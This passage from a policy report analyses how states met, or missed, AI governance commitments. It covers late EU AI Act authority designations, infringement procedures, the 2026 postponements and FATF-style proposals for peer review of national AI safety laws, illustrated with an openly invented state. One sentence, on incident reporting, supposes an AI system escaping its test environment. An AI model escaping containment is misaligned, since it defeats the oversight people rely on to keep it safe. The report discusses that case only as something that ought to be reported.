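The wording should also require that the regulator can demand access to a model and stop its release. Otherwise a state could comply by founding an institute that publishes reports, as many already have.

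Countries without a frontier developer need a duty they can carry out. They cannot supervise training in another country, but they can require evidence of testing from companies that want to sell in theirs. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over how much this would achieve. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give full safety documents only to customers whose governments demand them. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would cost too much. If Christoph is right, the standard should be that these countries check the test results, because a rule about documents might change only the documents companies hand over.

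More precise wording would attract fewer signatures. As Downs and colleagues argued about treaties in general, states avoid commitments they expect to break, and some of the 22 leaders who signed the Call would probably not have accepted a date. But a smaller group that accepted a date could begin reviewing its members, which the present signatories cannot do.

Incident reporting is probably the easiest duty to start with. The signatories of the Call already support it, and a government does not need a frontier developer on its territory to receive a report and pass it on. Only six of 24 countries have stable arrangements for it, so a deadline would require most governments to change something. The parties would first have to decide whether to include near misses. Near misses should count, because other governments would want to hear about an AI system that escaped its test environment, even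 if it did no damage.

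## Missed deadlines under the EU AI Act

Unlike the declarations, the EU's AI Act places a binding duty with a deadline on every member state. Each of the 27 governments had to name the authorities that would enforce the Act in its country by 2 August 2025. In November 2026, more than 15 months later, 16 were still late. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had chosen no authority, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions that still needed formal approval. The European Commission confirmed this, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site ot.gr.

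### What governments had to do

Each state must have at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI systems, and one market surveillance authority, which polices the systems on sale. The market surveillance authority can demand a company's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Governments must also pass a law that sets the penalties and empowers the authorities (Euronews, 2025).

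These authorities deal mostly with particular uses of AI, such as recruitment software or banned forms of social scoring. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Frontier developers are therefore supervised in Europe even though some governments missed their deadlines. Those governments' record is good evidence of how states treat AI commitments with deadlines, but weaker evidence of how they would supervise frontier AI.

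The gaps still matter for enforcement. An EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission relies on national authorities and the AI Office to enforce it, although victims can also go straight to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). In 2025 Hungary introduced a law allowing facial recognition at Pride events, which legal experts consider a breach of the Act (Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*). Hungary has no authority to receive a complaint about the law, though one appointed by the same government might not have acted on it.

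### Why so many were late

Governments had plenty of notice. The Commission planned to start writing to all 27 on 8 April 2024, before the Act was in force, to urge them to make their appointments (Agence Europe). A week before the deadline, most were still behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their plans. Seven had named a regulator by September 2025 (ECO's *Portugal is not alone*). The Commission's list had only eight by March 2026, and three of those decisions were still awaiting final adoption (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In June, artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026), a site that tracks the law, rated the position clear in nine states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. According to the November figures, 11 states met the deadline. These sources differ in what they accept as a designation, but they all show slow progress.

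Lack of money and staff is one explanation. "Most member states are almost broke," said Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, in PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*. He added that they were losing AI specialists to companies that pay far more. These shortages better explain why an authority is weak than why a state has none, because a government can give the job to an existing regulator, as Latvia did with its consumer protection centre and Lithuania with its telecoms regulator. Governments have also caught up on an easier duty. Several were late in naming the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act (MLex's *Several EU countries missed deadline to set up AI fundamental rights supervisors*), but all 27 had done so by June 2026.

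Market surveillance is harder to assign because many regulators have a claim to part of it. The draft plans in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* mostly split the work among several authorities, so ministries had to agree on the split and parliaments then had to pass it. Germany has now given the central role to its Federal Network Agency and left banks and insurers to the financial regulator, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Austria set up an AI service desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator but still has not appointed an authority.

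Some governments also had reason to wait, because the EU was amending the Act. Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, partly blames the amendments for her country's delay. She would prefer a single EU authority, and said Estonia could take the necessary decisions early in the next parliament's term (ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*).

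### The infringement procedure

The Commission can respond to a missed deadline with an infringement procedure, its legal process against a member state that breaches EU law. It first sends a letter of formal notice, which usually gives the government two months to reply and correct the fault. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission can send a reasoned opinion, which is a formal request to comply, and then take the state to the Court of Justice. The Commission takes each of these decisions itself, so governments cannot vote to spare each other as they did over deficits in 2003. But it is free to do nothing, and an individual MEP cannot force it to act.

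How soon the EU's Court of Justice can fine a state depends on the type of law. A directive sets a goal, and each state must write it into national law by a deadline and notify the Commission. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly. Under the EU's treaties, the Court can fine a state in its first ruling only if the state failed to notify the Commission of the laws that carry out a directive. For other breaches, including those of the AI Act, the Court must rule twice before it can impose a fine.

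| Step | Directive not written into national law | Duty in a regulation, such as naming an AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal notice | Usually two months to reply | The same |
| 2. Reasoned opinion | Usually two months to comply | The same |
| 3. First court case | The Court can impose a fine | The Court can only find a breach |
| 4. If the state still does not comply | The state may owe daily penalties | The Commission sends another formal notice |
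| 5. Second court case | Not needed | The Court can impose a fine |

The shortcut makes sense for directives because a missing notification is easy to prove. A missing AI authority is just as easy to prove, because it shows up as a blank on the Commission's list, but the treaties do not allow the shortcut in that case.

The second round can take years. In 1992 the Court found that Greece had broken EU waste law over a dump in Crete, but it took until 2000 to impose a fine of €20,000 a day. A government that names its AI authority promptly after a first judgment would pay little more than legal costs. In Downs and colleagues' terms, that penalty is far too small to outweigh any gain from delay.

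### Letters over other laws

The Commission moved much faster in 2026 against states that were late with directives. In July it sent formal notices over 15 directives, some only about two months after the deadline, according to The Brussels Times. All 27 states received one over the energy performance of buildings, and 23 over environmental crime. In September it wrote to all 27 over industrial pollution and to 26 over gas and hydrogen markets, where only Italy had notified its laws in time (The Brussels Times). The Commission is therefore willing to act against most or all member states at once, but it sent no such round of letters over the AI authorities.

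A closer parallel is the EU's Deforestation Regulation, which is meant to keep goods linked to forest destruction off the European market. It set a deadline of 30 December 2023 for governments to designate authorities, as the AI Act also requires. According to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026), the Commission sent formal notices to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland on 19 November 2026, almost three years after that deadline. At the same pace, the first letters under the AI Act would go out in mid-2028. The delay suggests that the Commission is slow to enforce this kind of duty in general, not only under the AI Act.

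Bulgaria's letter was only about rubber, the one product for which it had not named an authority. Bulgaria had no AI authority at all, yet none of the three decisions against it that month concerned the AI Act, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The early steps can take years. In one of the three cases, the Commission sent a formal notice about Bulgaria's rules for seasonal workers in April 2023 and a reasoned opinion only in November 2026.

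Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, wrote to the Commission asking it to open formal proceedings against the governments that had not met their obligations under the AI Act. He said they should stop blaming the EU for falling behind in the AI race while missing their own deadlines. No public reply had appeared by early December. The Commission did criticise Estonia in November and call for quick action, but ERR News mentions no formal notice. On its website, the Commission says only that it "may launch" a procedure against a state that misses the date, without saying when.

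### The European AI Board

The Act creates the European AI Board, a body of peers in which each member state has one representative. The Board can advise the Commission and governments, help coordinate national authorities, share expertise, and issue recommendations and opinions on its own initiative. But it cannot rate countries, set them deadlines or penalise them, and only the Commission can open an infringement procedure.

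At the Board's tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, members compared their experience of market surveillance, prohibited practices, training in the use of AI, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. They also approved rules for an elected chair with a two-year term. Uuk's summary mentions no discussion of the missing authorities. The Board thus helps states learn from one another, as OECD reviews aim to do, but with almost none of the pressure those reviews apply.

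The Board's members would find it awkward to apply pressure, because most of them represent late governments. At a meeting in March 2025, only Denmark, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Romania sent regulators, and most of the others sent ministry officials, according to Euronews. Those officials would have had to criticise their own ministries. In September 2025, 31 civil society groups objected that almost all governments had missed their obligations just as they were about to advise, through the Board, on whether to "stop the clock" on the Act (epicenter.works).

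The Act as adopted in 2024 contains the beginnings of a review. Every two years each government must report to the Commission on its authorities' money and staff and say whether they are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the Board, which can discuss them and make recommendations. The reports cover what Schwab and colleagues could not measure from legal texts. However, governments assess themselves, nobody visits to check, and a state without an authority has little to report. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for naming the authorities.

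### The postponements of 2026

The EU moved other deadlines while governments were missing this one. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. Negotiators had broadly agreed on new dates by 28 April 2026, but talks broke down that day over products that other EU safety laws already cover (IAPP's *AI Act Omnibus*). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems would have applied.

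| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Name national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

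The postponement can be defended as a realistic adjustment. Companies were supposed to show that they met the high-risk rules by following technical standards, but the two bodies writing those standards missed their own 2025 deadline, according to eTrade for all. Without the standards, companies would have had no agreed method for meeting the rules. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission published the first one, on quality management, only in late 2026. Lawmakers also resisted an open-ended delay. In December 2025 governments complained that the Commission's proposal lacked clear criteria and predictability (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties*), and the final law has fixed dates that do not depend on the standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another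 extension and notes that the law also added new bans and stronger enforcement tools.

The less charitable reading is that governments benefit from delay. In the amendment's recitals, lawmakers cited both the late national authorities and the late standards as reasons for the change. Governments that had missed their deadline thus helped to create a reason for postponing the rules their authorities were meant to enforce. Estonia's minister has since used the amendment to explain why her country is still late. The civil society groups had already argued in September 2025 that the Commission's passivity was encouraging governments to hesitate. That month, a Commission official told the European Parliament that an overall moratorium was "not on the table". Two months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

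The delay will also have a lasting effect, because high-risk systems that companies put on the market before the new dates generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for as long as its maker doesn't significantly change the design.

The late standards are probably enough to explain why the EU postponed the high-risk dates, so governments did not gain the extra time simply by delaying. But late standards are no excuse for failing to designate an authority, because a government can choose a regulator without a technical standard, and 11 governments did.

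Lawmakers also responded to weak national enforcement by giving some of the work to the Commission. According to the Council of the EU, the amendment clarified the AI Office's powers over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both. Pakosta wants to go further, and said that Estonia and the Finnish prime minister were leading EU efforts on the question. Central enforcement would solve the problem of late states by taking the duty away from them. This is possible only because the EU already has an executive with its own powers, which a group of states outside the EU would first have to create.

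## How an escalation procedure for AI safety laws would work

Without an executive like the European Commission, states would have to hold each other to their AI safety laws. Researchers and former officials have proposed ways to do this since 2023, mostly by borrowing from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). They have written much more about who should examine whom than about how long each step should take.

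### Certifying states instead of companies

The idea goes back to two papers that share three authors. In one of them, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed four international bodies. One of these, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues rank the ways of monitoring by how intrusive they are. Self-reporting is the least intrusive. The FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping go further by examining a country's rules and sometimes its enforcement. International inspection of data centres would be the most intrusive and the hardest to agree on.

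Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worked out the middle option, which they call jurisdictional certification, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new International AI Organization would certify states, not companies, as meeting AI safety standards. A state would have to write the standards into its law and show that it can enforce them, and the assessors would probably judge results as well, as the FATF does. In one version, each state would license the development of models above a threshold of computing power, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.

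The pressure would come from trade, as it does in aviation. The UN's aviation agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short. Similarly, certified states would refuse AI products with an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain, and could refuse to sell that country advanced chips.

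Trager and colleagues add that a state might have to adopt these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Governments usually hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to change the rules or lose its certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others could follow.

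### Proposals that copy financial regulation

*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposes a forum under the G20 that would work without a treaty. Members would review one another's regulators, and a poor review is supposed to drive investors away. Large AI companies would vote too, but governments together would have twice as many votes. Each government would get at least one vote, with more for hosting more of these companies. The United States hosts the most, so it would have the largest say in whether its own regulator passed.

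In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute, an American non-profit, sees the FATF as a model for the G7's Hiroshima Process. Shankar suggests that national AI safety institutes could do for AI what financial intelligence units do for money laundering, and that regional bodies could adapt the standards. But Shankar doubts that the grey and black lists would transfer easily, and notes criticism that the FATF sets too many requirements and reacts slowly to new kinds of crime.

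Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group, wants panels of public and private experts to assess both companies and states, with increasingly serious consequences for those that fall short. Wagman (2026), in *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, rejects the comparison with nuclear arms control because nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites, whereas private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure. Norway's prime minister had the nuclear model in mind when he launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

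Gabriela Ramos, a former OECD chief of staff, wrote in IPS Journal in October 2026 that governments can create a body quickly when they want one, as they did with the FATF. For AI she recommends an independent technical staff like the one that supports the Anti-Bribery Convention, whose country assessments pass by consensus minus one. She would also apply the Convention's principle of functional equivalence, under which countries may write different laws if the results are comparable.

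| Proposal | Who is examined | Pressure on a state that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | States, perhaps data centres | Less access to AI technology or computing power; import limits |
| Trager and colleagues | States | Import bans; limits on chip exports |
| SCSP | National regulators | Investors' reactions |
| Shankar | States | Perhaps less access to AI systems or cloud services |
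| Wagman | States and companies | Loss of trust, market access and cooperation |
| Ramos in IPS Journal | States | None specified |

Other proposals would subject only companies to review. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants an American-led body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). He would base it on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the US administration would soon agree on something similar. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments and civil society should help set such standards, and cites the FATF's blacklisting as the kind of enforcement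 the standards need. Such a body would be compatible with a review of states, because foreign reviewers would need a national regulator to examine, and in the United States this body could be that regulator.

### An invented example

No government has tried any of this, so this example is made up. Suppose 30 states agree to bring AI safety laws with six elements into force by 31 December 2028. One of them, Velland, hosts a frontier developer that sells its models abroad. In early 2029, reviewers from three other states rate Velland's law on the FATF's four-grade scale.

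| Element | What the standard requires | What Velland has | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Tests for listed dangers before any frontier model goes on sale | Tests only for models trained in Velland | Partially compliant |
| Incident reporting | Developers report serious incidents to the regulator within 72 hours | The same | Compliant |
| Independent evaluation | An evaluator without ties to the developer checks the tests | Voluntary | Non-compliant |
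| Funded regulator | A named authority with the budget and staff to examine models | An authority with 6 of its 30 posts filled | Partially compliant |
| Penalties | Fines that exceed the gain from a breach | Large fines, but lower for a first offence | Largely compliant |
| Power to halt | The regulator can stop the release or use of a model at once | Only a court can, after a full hearing | Partially compliant |

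The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposed the 72-hour limit in July 2026 (Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*).

The threshold for referral also follows the FATF, which refers a country with at least three poor ratings on its six core Recommendations. Velland has four such ratings. A further rule would refer any state rated non-compliant on the power to halt, because a regulator without that power can do little about a dangerous model it finds.

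After referral, Velland moves up the ladder whenever the time for a rung runs out and faults remain.

| Rung | What happens | Months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Reviewers rate the law, Velland replies, and the members adopt and publish the ratings | 4 | 4 |
| Correction | Advisers help Velland fix the faults, and it stays off any list | 6 | 10 |
| Public list | Velland commits to a dated action plan, and the members name it as a lagging state | 8 | 18 |
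| Final notice | A delegation meets ministers and party leaders | 3 | 21 |
| Trade measures | Other members restrict sales of Velland's frontier models | Until Velland complies | |

Each stage deals with a different cause of delay. With outside advice and some money, Velland fills its regulator's posts and extends testing to imported models during the six months of correction. Its law still doesn't require independent evaluation or include the power to halt, and its developer has lobbied parliament against both. The public list gives supporters of reform an argument, and parliament makes independent evaluation compulsory. By month 18 only the power to halt is missing. Adding it would cost little and need no specialists, so the government has no excuse left, and the peers can be fairly sure that Velland is delaying on purpose.

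Three rules make the procedure harder to stall. It moves to its next stage automatically unless two-thirds of the other members vote to stop it, much like the EU's deficit fines since 2011. From month 4, the other members' regulators stop relying on Velland's approvals and ask its developer for test results themselves, which reduces what Velland gains from delay. The pressure ends within a month of the reviewers confirming that the last element is in force, so the government knows exactly how to end it.

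Velland is a convenient case because it is too small to threaten anyone, is rich enough to reform, and has a company that could lose foreign customers. A large state would probably reject the automatic rule before signing.

### Twenty-one months of AI progress

The escalation procedure takes 21 months to reach its first penalty. The FATF takes about twice as long, roughly 42 months. Its evaluation takes about 14 months, it can add a priority country to the grey list 16 months after that, and it considers the country's overall progress another 12 months later.

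A common measure of AI progress is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, calls this the time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put its doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for the stricter test of succeeding 80 per cent of the time. If the horizon doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

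2^(t/d)

| Doubling time | Growth in 21 months | Growth in 42 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | about 10 times | about 90 times |
| 4.2 months | 32 times | about 1,000 times |
| 89 days | about 145 times | about 21,000 times |

Suppose the best model can do a 16-hour task when Velland misses its deadline. At the middle rate, models could do 512-hour tasks, or about 13 working weeks, by the time the trade measures begin.

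These figures may be far too high. They assume that the trend continues for years, and a shortage of money, computing power or new ideas could slow it. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because its tests contain too few long tasks. A model's danger also doesn't rise in proportion to its time horizon. But even at the slowest rate in the table, reviewers would be dealing with very different models at the end of the procedure than at the start.

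A peer review therefore cannot stop a particular model, but it can make sure that each national regulator has the power to do so within days. That power should come first. For that element alone, the members could skip the correction period and the action plan and go straight from the review to the final notice. The penalty would then start after seven months, during which the horizon would roughly triple at the middle rate. Ramos also wants a separate emergency mechanism that would not have to wait for a review.

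### Few states host frontier developers

Komaitis (2026) reports in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that more than 30 countries had signed the Call for Control by mid-October 2026. But a review without the United States and China would still miss most frontier developers.

Licensing data centres, as Trager and colleagues propose, would give many more states something to supervise, because computing power is spread more widely than developers are. It would also make it harder for a developer to avoid one country's strict rules by training its models in a country with lax ones. The FATF reviews small financial centres to prevent the same kind of evasion.

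Small states need not build a full regulator. Trager and colleagues suggest that the new organisation could monitor companies for any state that asked, while the state kept the power to punish them. States have pooled help in aviation before. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials, and France, Britain and Singapore offered courses.

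This help does not resolve who is qualified to review the United States or China. Ramos points out that bank supervisors can judge one another because they do roughly the same job in every country, whereas few governments have an AI ministry. A review limited to willing states would be useful mainly because it could train the reviewers and settle the standard before a large state joined, if one ever did.

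### Good laws and unsafe laboratories

Velland could have all six elements in force while its developer trained an unsafe model, and this is the most serious limit on reviewing laws. The FATF has the same problem in a milder form. It reports in *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 Évian summit, that 69 per cent of the jurisdictions assessed had major structural deficiencies, and that countries struggle to turn the standards into effective action.

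Adding effectiveness ratings would help. Reviewers could choose three models at random and ask the regulator for files showing which tests the developer ran, what the regulator found, and what changed before release. The OECD's bribery reviews seem to have changed companies' behaviour only after reviewers began to examine cases in this way. A regulator that has never asked a developer to change anything would at least have to explain why.

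But the files are only as reliable as the tests. Komaitis warns that governments risk depending on the companies they regulate for the evidence they need to regulate them. Komaitis recommends building testing capacity in many countries and connecting it through common standards, much as separate organisations run different parts of the internet. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, made a related point about inspections when he said that people would trust a lift less if they read on a sign that the owner of the house had inspected it.

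Technical checks could replace some of this trust. Under the licensing that Trager and colleagues describe, a developer would tell the regulator before training which hardware it planned to use, and the regulator could confirm by technical means that the training ran there. Outside evaluators could repeat a sample of the safety tests. Some tests require only questioning a model and reading its answers, while others require access to its internal workings or its training environment.

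Even these checks would not prove that a laboratory is safe, because the capabilities of frontier models are hard to predict and the science of testing them is young. Reviewers could conclude with some confidence that a regulator had been negligent, but they could not certify that a diligent regulator had caught everything.

### Company and state secrets

More thorough checks reveal more secrets to the people doing them. Trager and colleagues worry that an international body's staff could pick up valuable algorithms or training methods, and that spies could copy the body's data. States with weaker AI industries might join to gain technical knowledge, as some scholars believe happened at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

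They would leave each developer to its home regulator. International reviewers would examine the regulator without needing to see the model. In Velland's case, the reviewers might read a test report with the training methods blacked out. This reduces the risk of leaks, but foreign governments have to trust the home regulator about the evidence it has most reason to hide. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might one day allow closer inspection of large training runs without revealing secrets. That would best suit the highest-stakes cases, but it would have to work before rivals would rely on it.

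Trager and colleagues also leave out AI that the state builds for its military or intelligence services, since governments would resist outside scrutiny of it. A government could use this exemption to hide a civilian project by putting it under a defence ministry. Reviewers could ask how many developers are exempt without asking what those developers do.

Governments may also use secrecy to protect themselves rather than their companies. The FATF has long kept its business among governments and the private sector, according to RUSI's *Opening the Door*. Britain is the first country to open its evaluation, due in 2027, to research and wider public involvement. An AI review could do the same from the start, because outsiders can comment on a regulator's budget, staffing and use of its powers without learning how any model works.

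### Standards that age

International standards take years to negotiate, and Ho and colleagues doubt that the usual process could keep up with AI. Thresholds go out of date fastest. In 2023, Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ calculations as an example of a licensing threshold, and California's threshold two years later was a hundred times higher. Regulators have good reason to raise the threshold as ordinary models grow, because otherwise they would have to examine too many models.

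Yet the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, by estimates that Ho and colleagues cite. Over a six-year review cycle like the FATF's, it would fall by a factor of

10³ = 1,000

A model that only a giant company could afford at the start of the cycle might be affordable for a university by the end. Part of the saving comes from better algorithms that need fewer calculations, so the later model might also fall below a threshold measured in calculations. No single threshold can track both the growing scale of the most advanced models and the falling cost of dangerous abilities.

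Wagman wants criteria that describe real-world outcomes because technical requirements would be obsolete within months. Most of the six elements in the example do this. "Developers must test for listed dangers" can stay in the law for years, while the members revise the list of dangers and the threshold every year. Ho and colleagues suggest bringing in faster expert bodies and letting small groups of states deal with urgent risks first.

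Frequent updates create a problem for the ladder, though. If the standard changes while Velland is carrying out its action plan, the government can complain, perhaps rightly, that its peers have changed the requirements partway through. Reviewers should hold each state to the version in force when the review began, except for urgent changes that apply to everyone at once. Functional equivalence also helps, because Velland could keep its own wording and procedures as long as its regulator could require the same tests as regulators in the other states.

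### Chips, cloud services and markets

The weakest part of SCSP's plan is its assumption that markets will punish states for a poor review, as they are thought to punish states on the grey list. Banks react to that list because their regulators can fine them for ignoring it, but no regulator would fine an investor for ignoring a list of states with weak AI laws. The members of an AI review would have to find something other than investment to withhold from states that do poorly.

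| Lever | Who can withhold it | Who needs it | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International payments | Banks that can move dollars and euros | Every country that trades | Informal transfers and stablecoins |
| Advanced chips | The few countries that make them or the machines behind them | States with developers or large data centres | Chips already installed keep working |
| Cloud services | A few large providers and their governments | Companies and public offices in most countries | Another provider, or domestic data centres |
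| Market access | Any government with a large market | States whose developers sell abroad | Online services that customs officers never see |

Chips are the easiest of these to control, because they are physical objects that only one owner can use at a time. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of some chips and chipmaking machines to China. But exporting governments also weigh other interests, so Trager and colleagues expect that certification would be necessary but not sufficient to buy chips. A government that expects to be refused chips whatever it does has no reason to reform its AI law to get them.

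Cloud providers can cut off a customer much faster than a chip embargo takes effect. Shankar thinks limits on cloud access are possible, but only if the G7 countries first agree on much more of their AI and data protection policy. Restricting market access is closest to what aviation authorities do, and it would affect Velland most directly, since its developer needs foreign customers. But blocking software is harder than turning away an aircraft, and Trager and colleagues accept that governments would need new kinds of controls.

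All three levers depend on governments deciding to use them, whereas a bank can react to a listing without asking anyone. Making restrictions a condition of membership would remove some of that discretion. Trager and colleagues cite in support a study of international treaties, which found that agreements enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But the study compared existing treaties, and governments may find it easier to attach trade penalties to agreements they already mean to keep.

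The penalty must also outweigh the gain from delay, under the condition Downs and colleagues set. Lost sales might be enough for Velland, but no loss of sales is likely to deter a government that believes a lead of a few months in AI will decide its military security. The United States would be hard to penalize with any of these levers because it controls much of the supply of all three.

States without an AI developer have no AI exports to lose, so their peers could only cut off the chips, cloud services or models that they buy. This would hurt hospitals and small firms because their parliament failed to pass a law, much as migrants and charities suffer when banks withdraw from a listed country. For most of these states, funding a regulator or offering to test models on their behalf would probably achieve more than a penalty.
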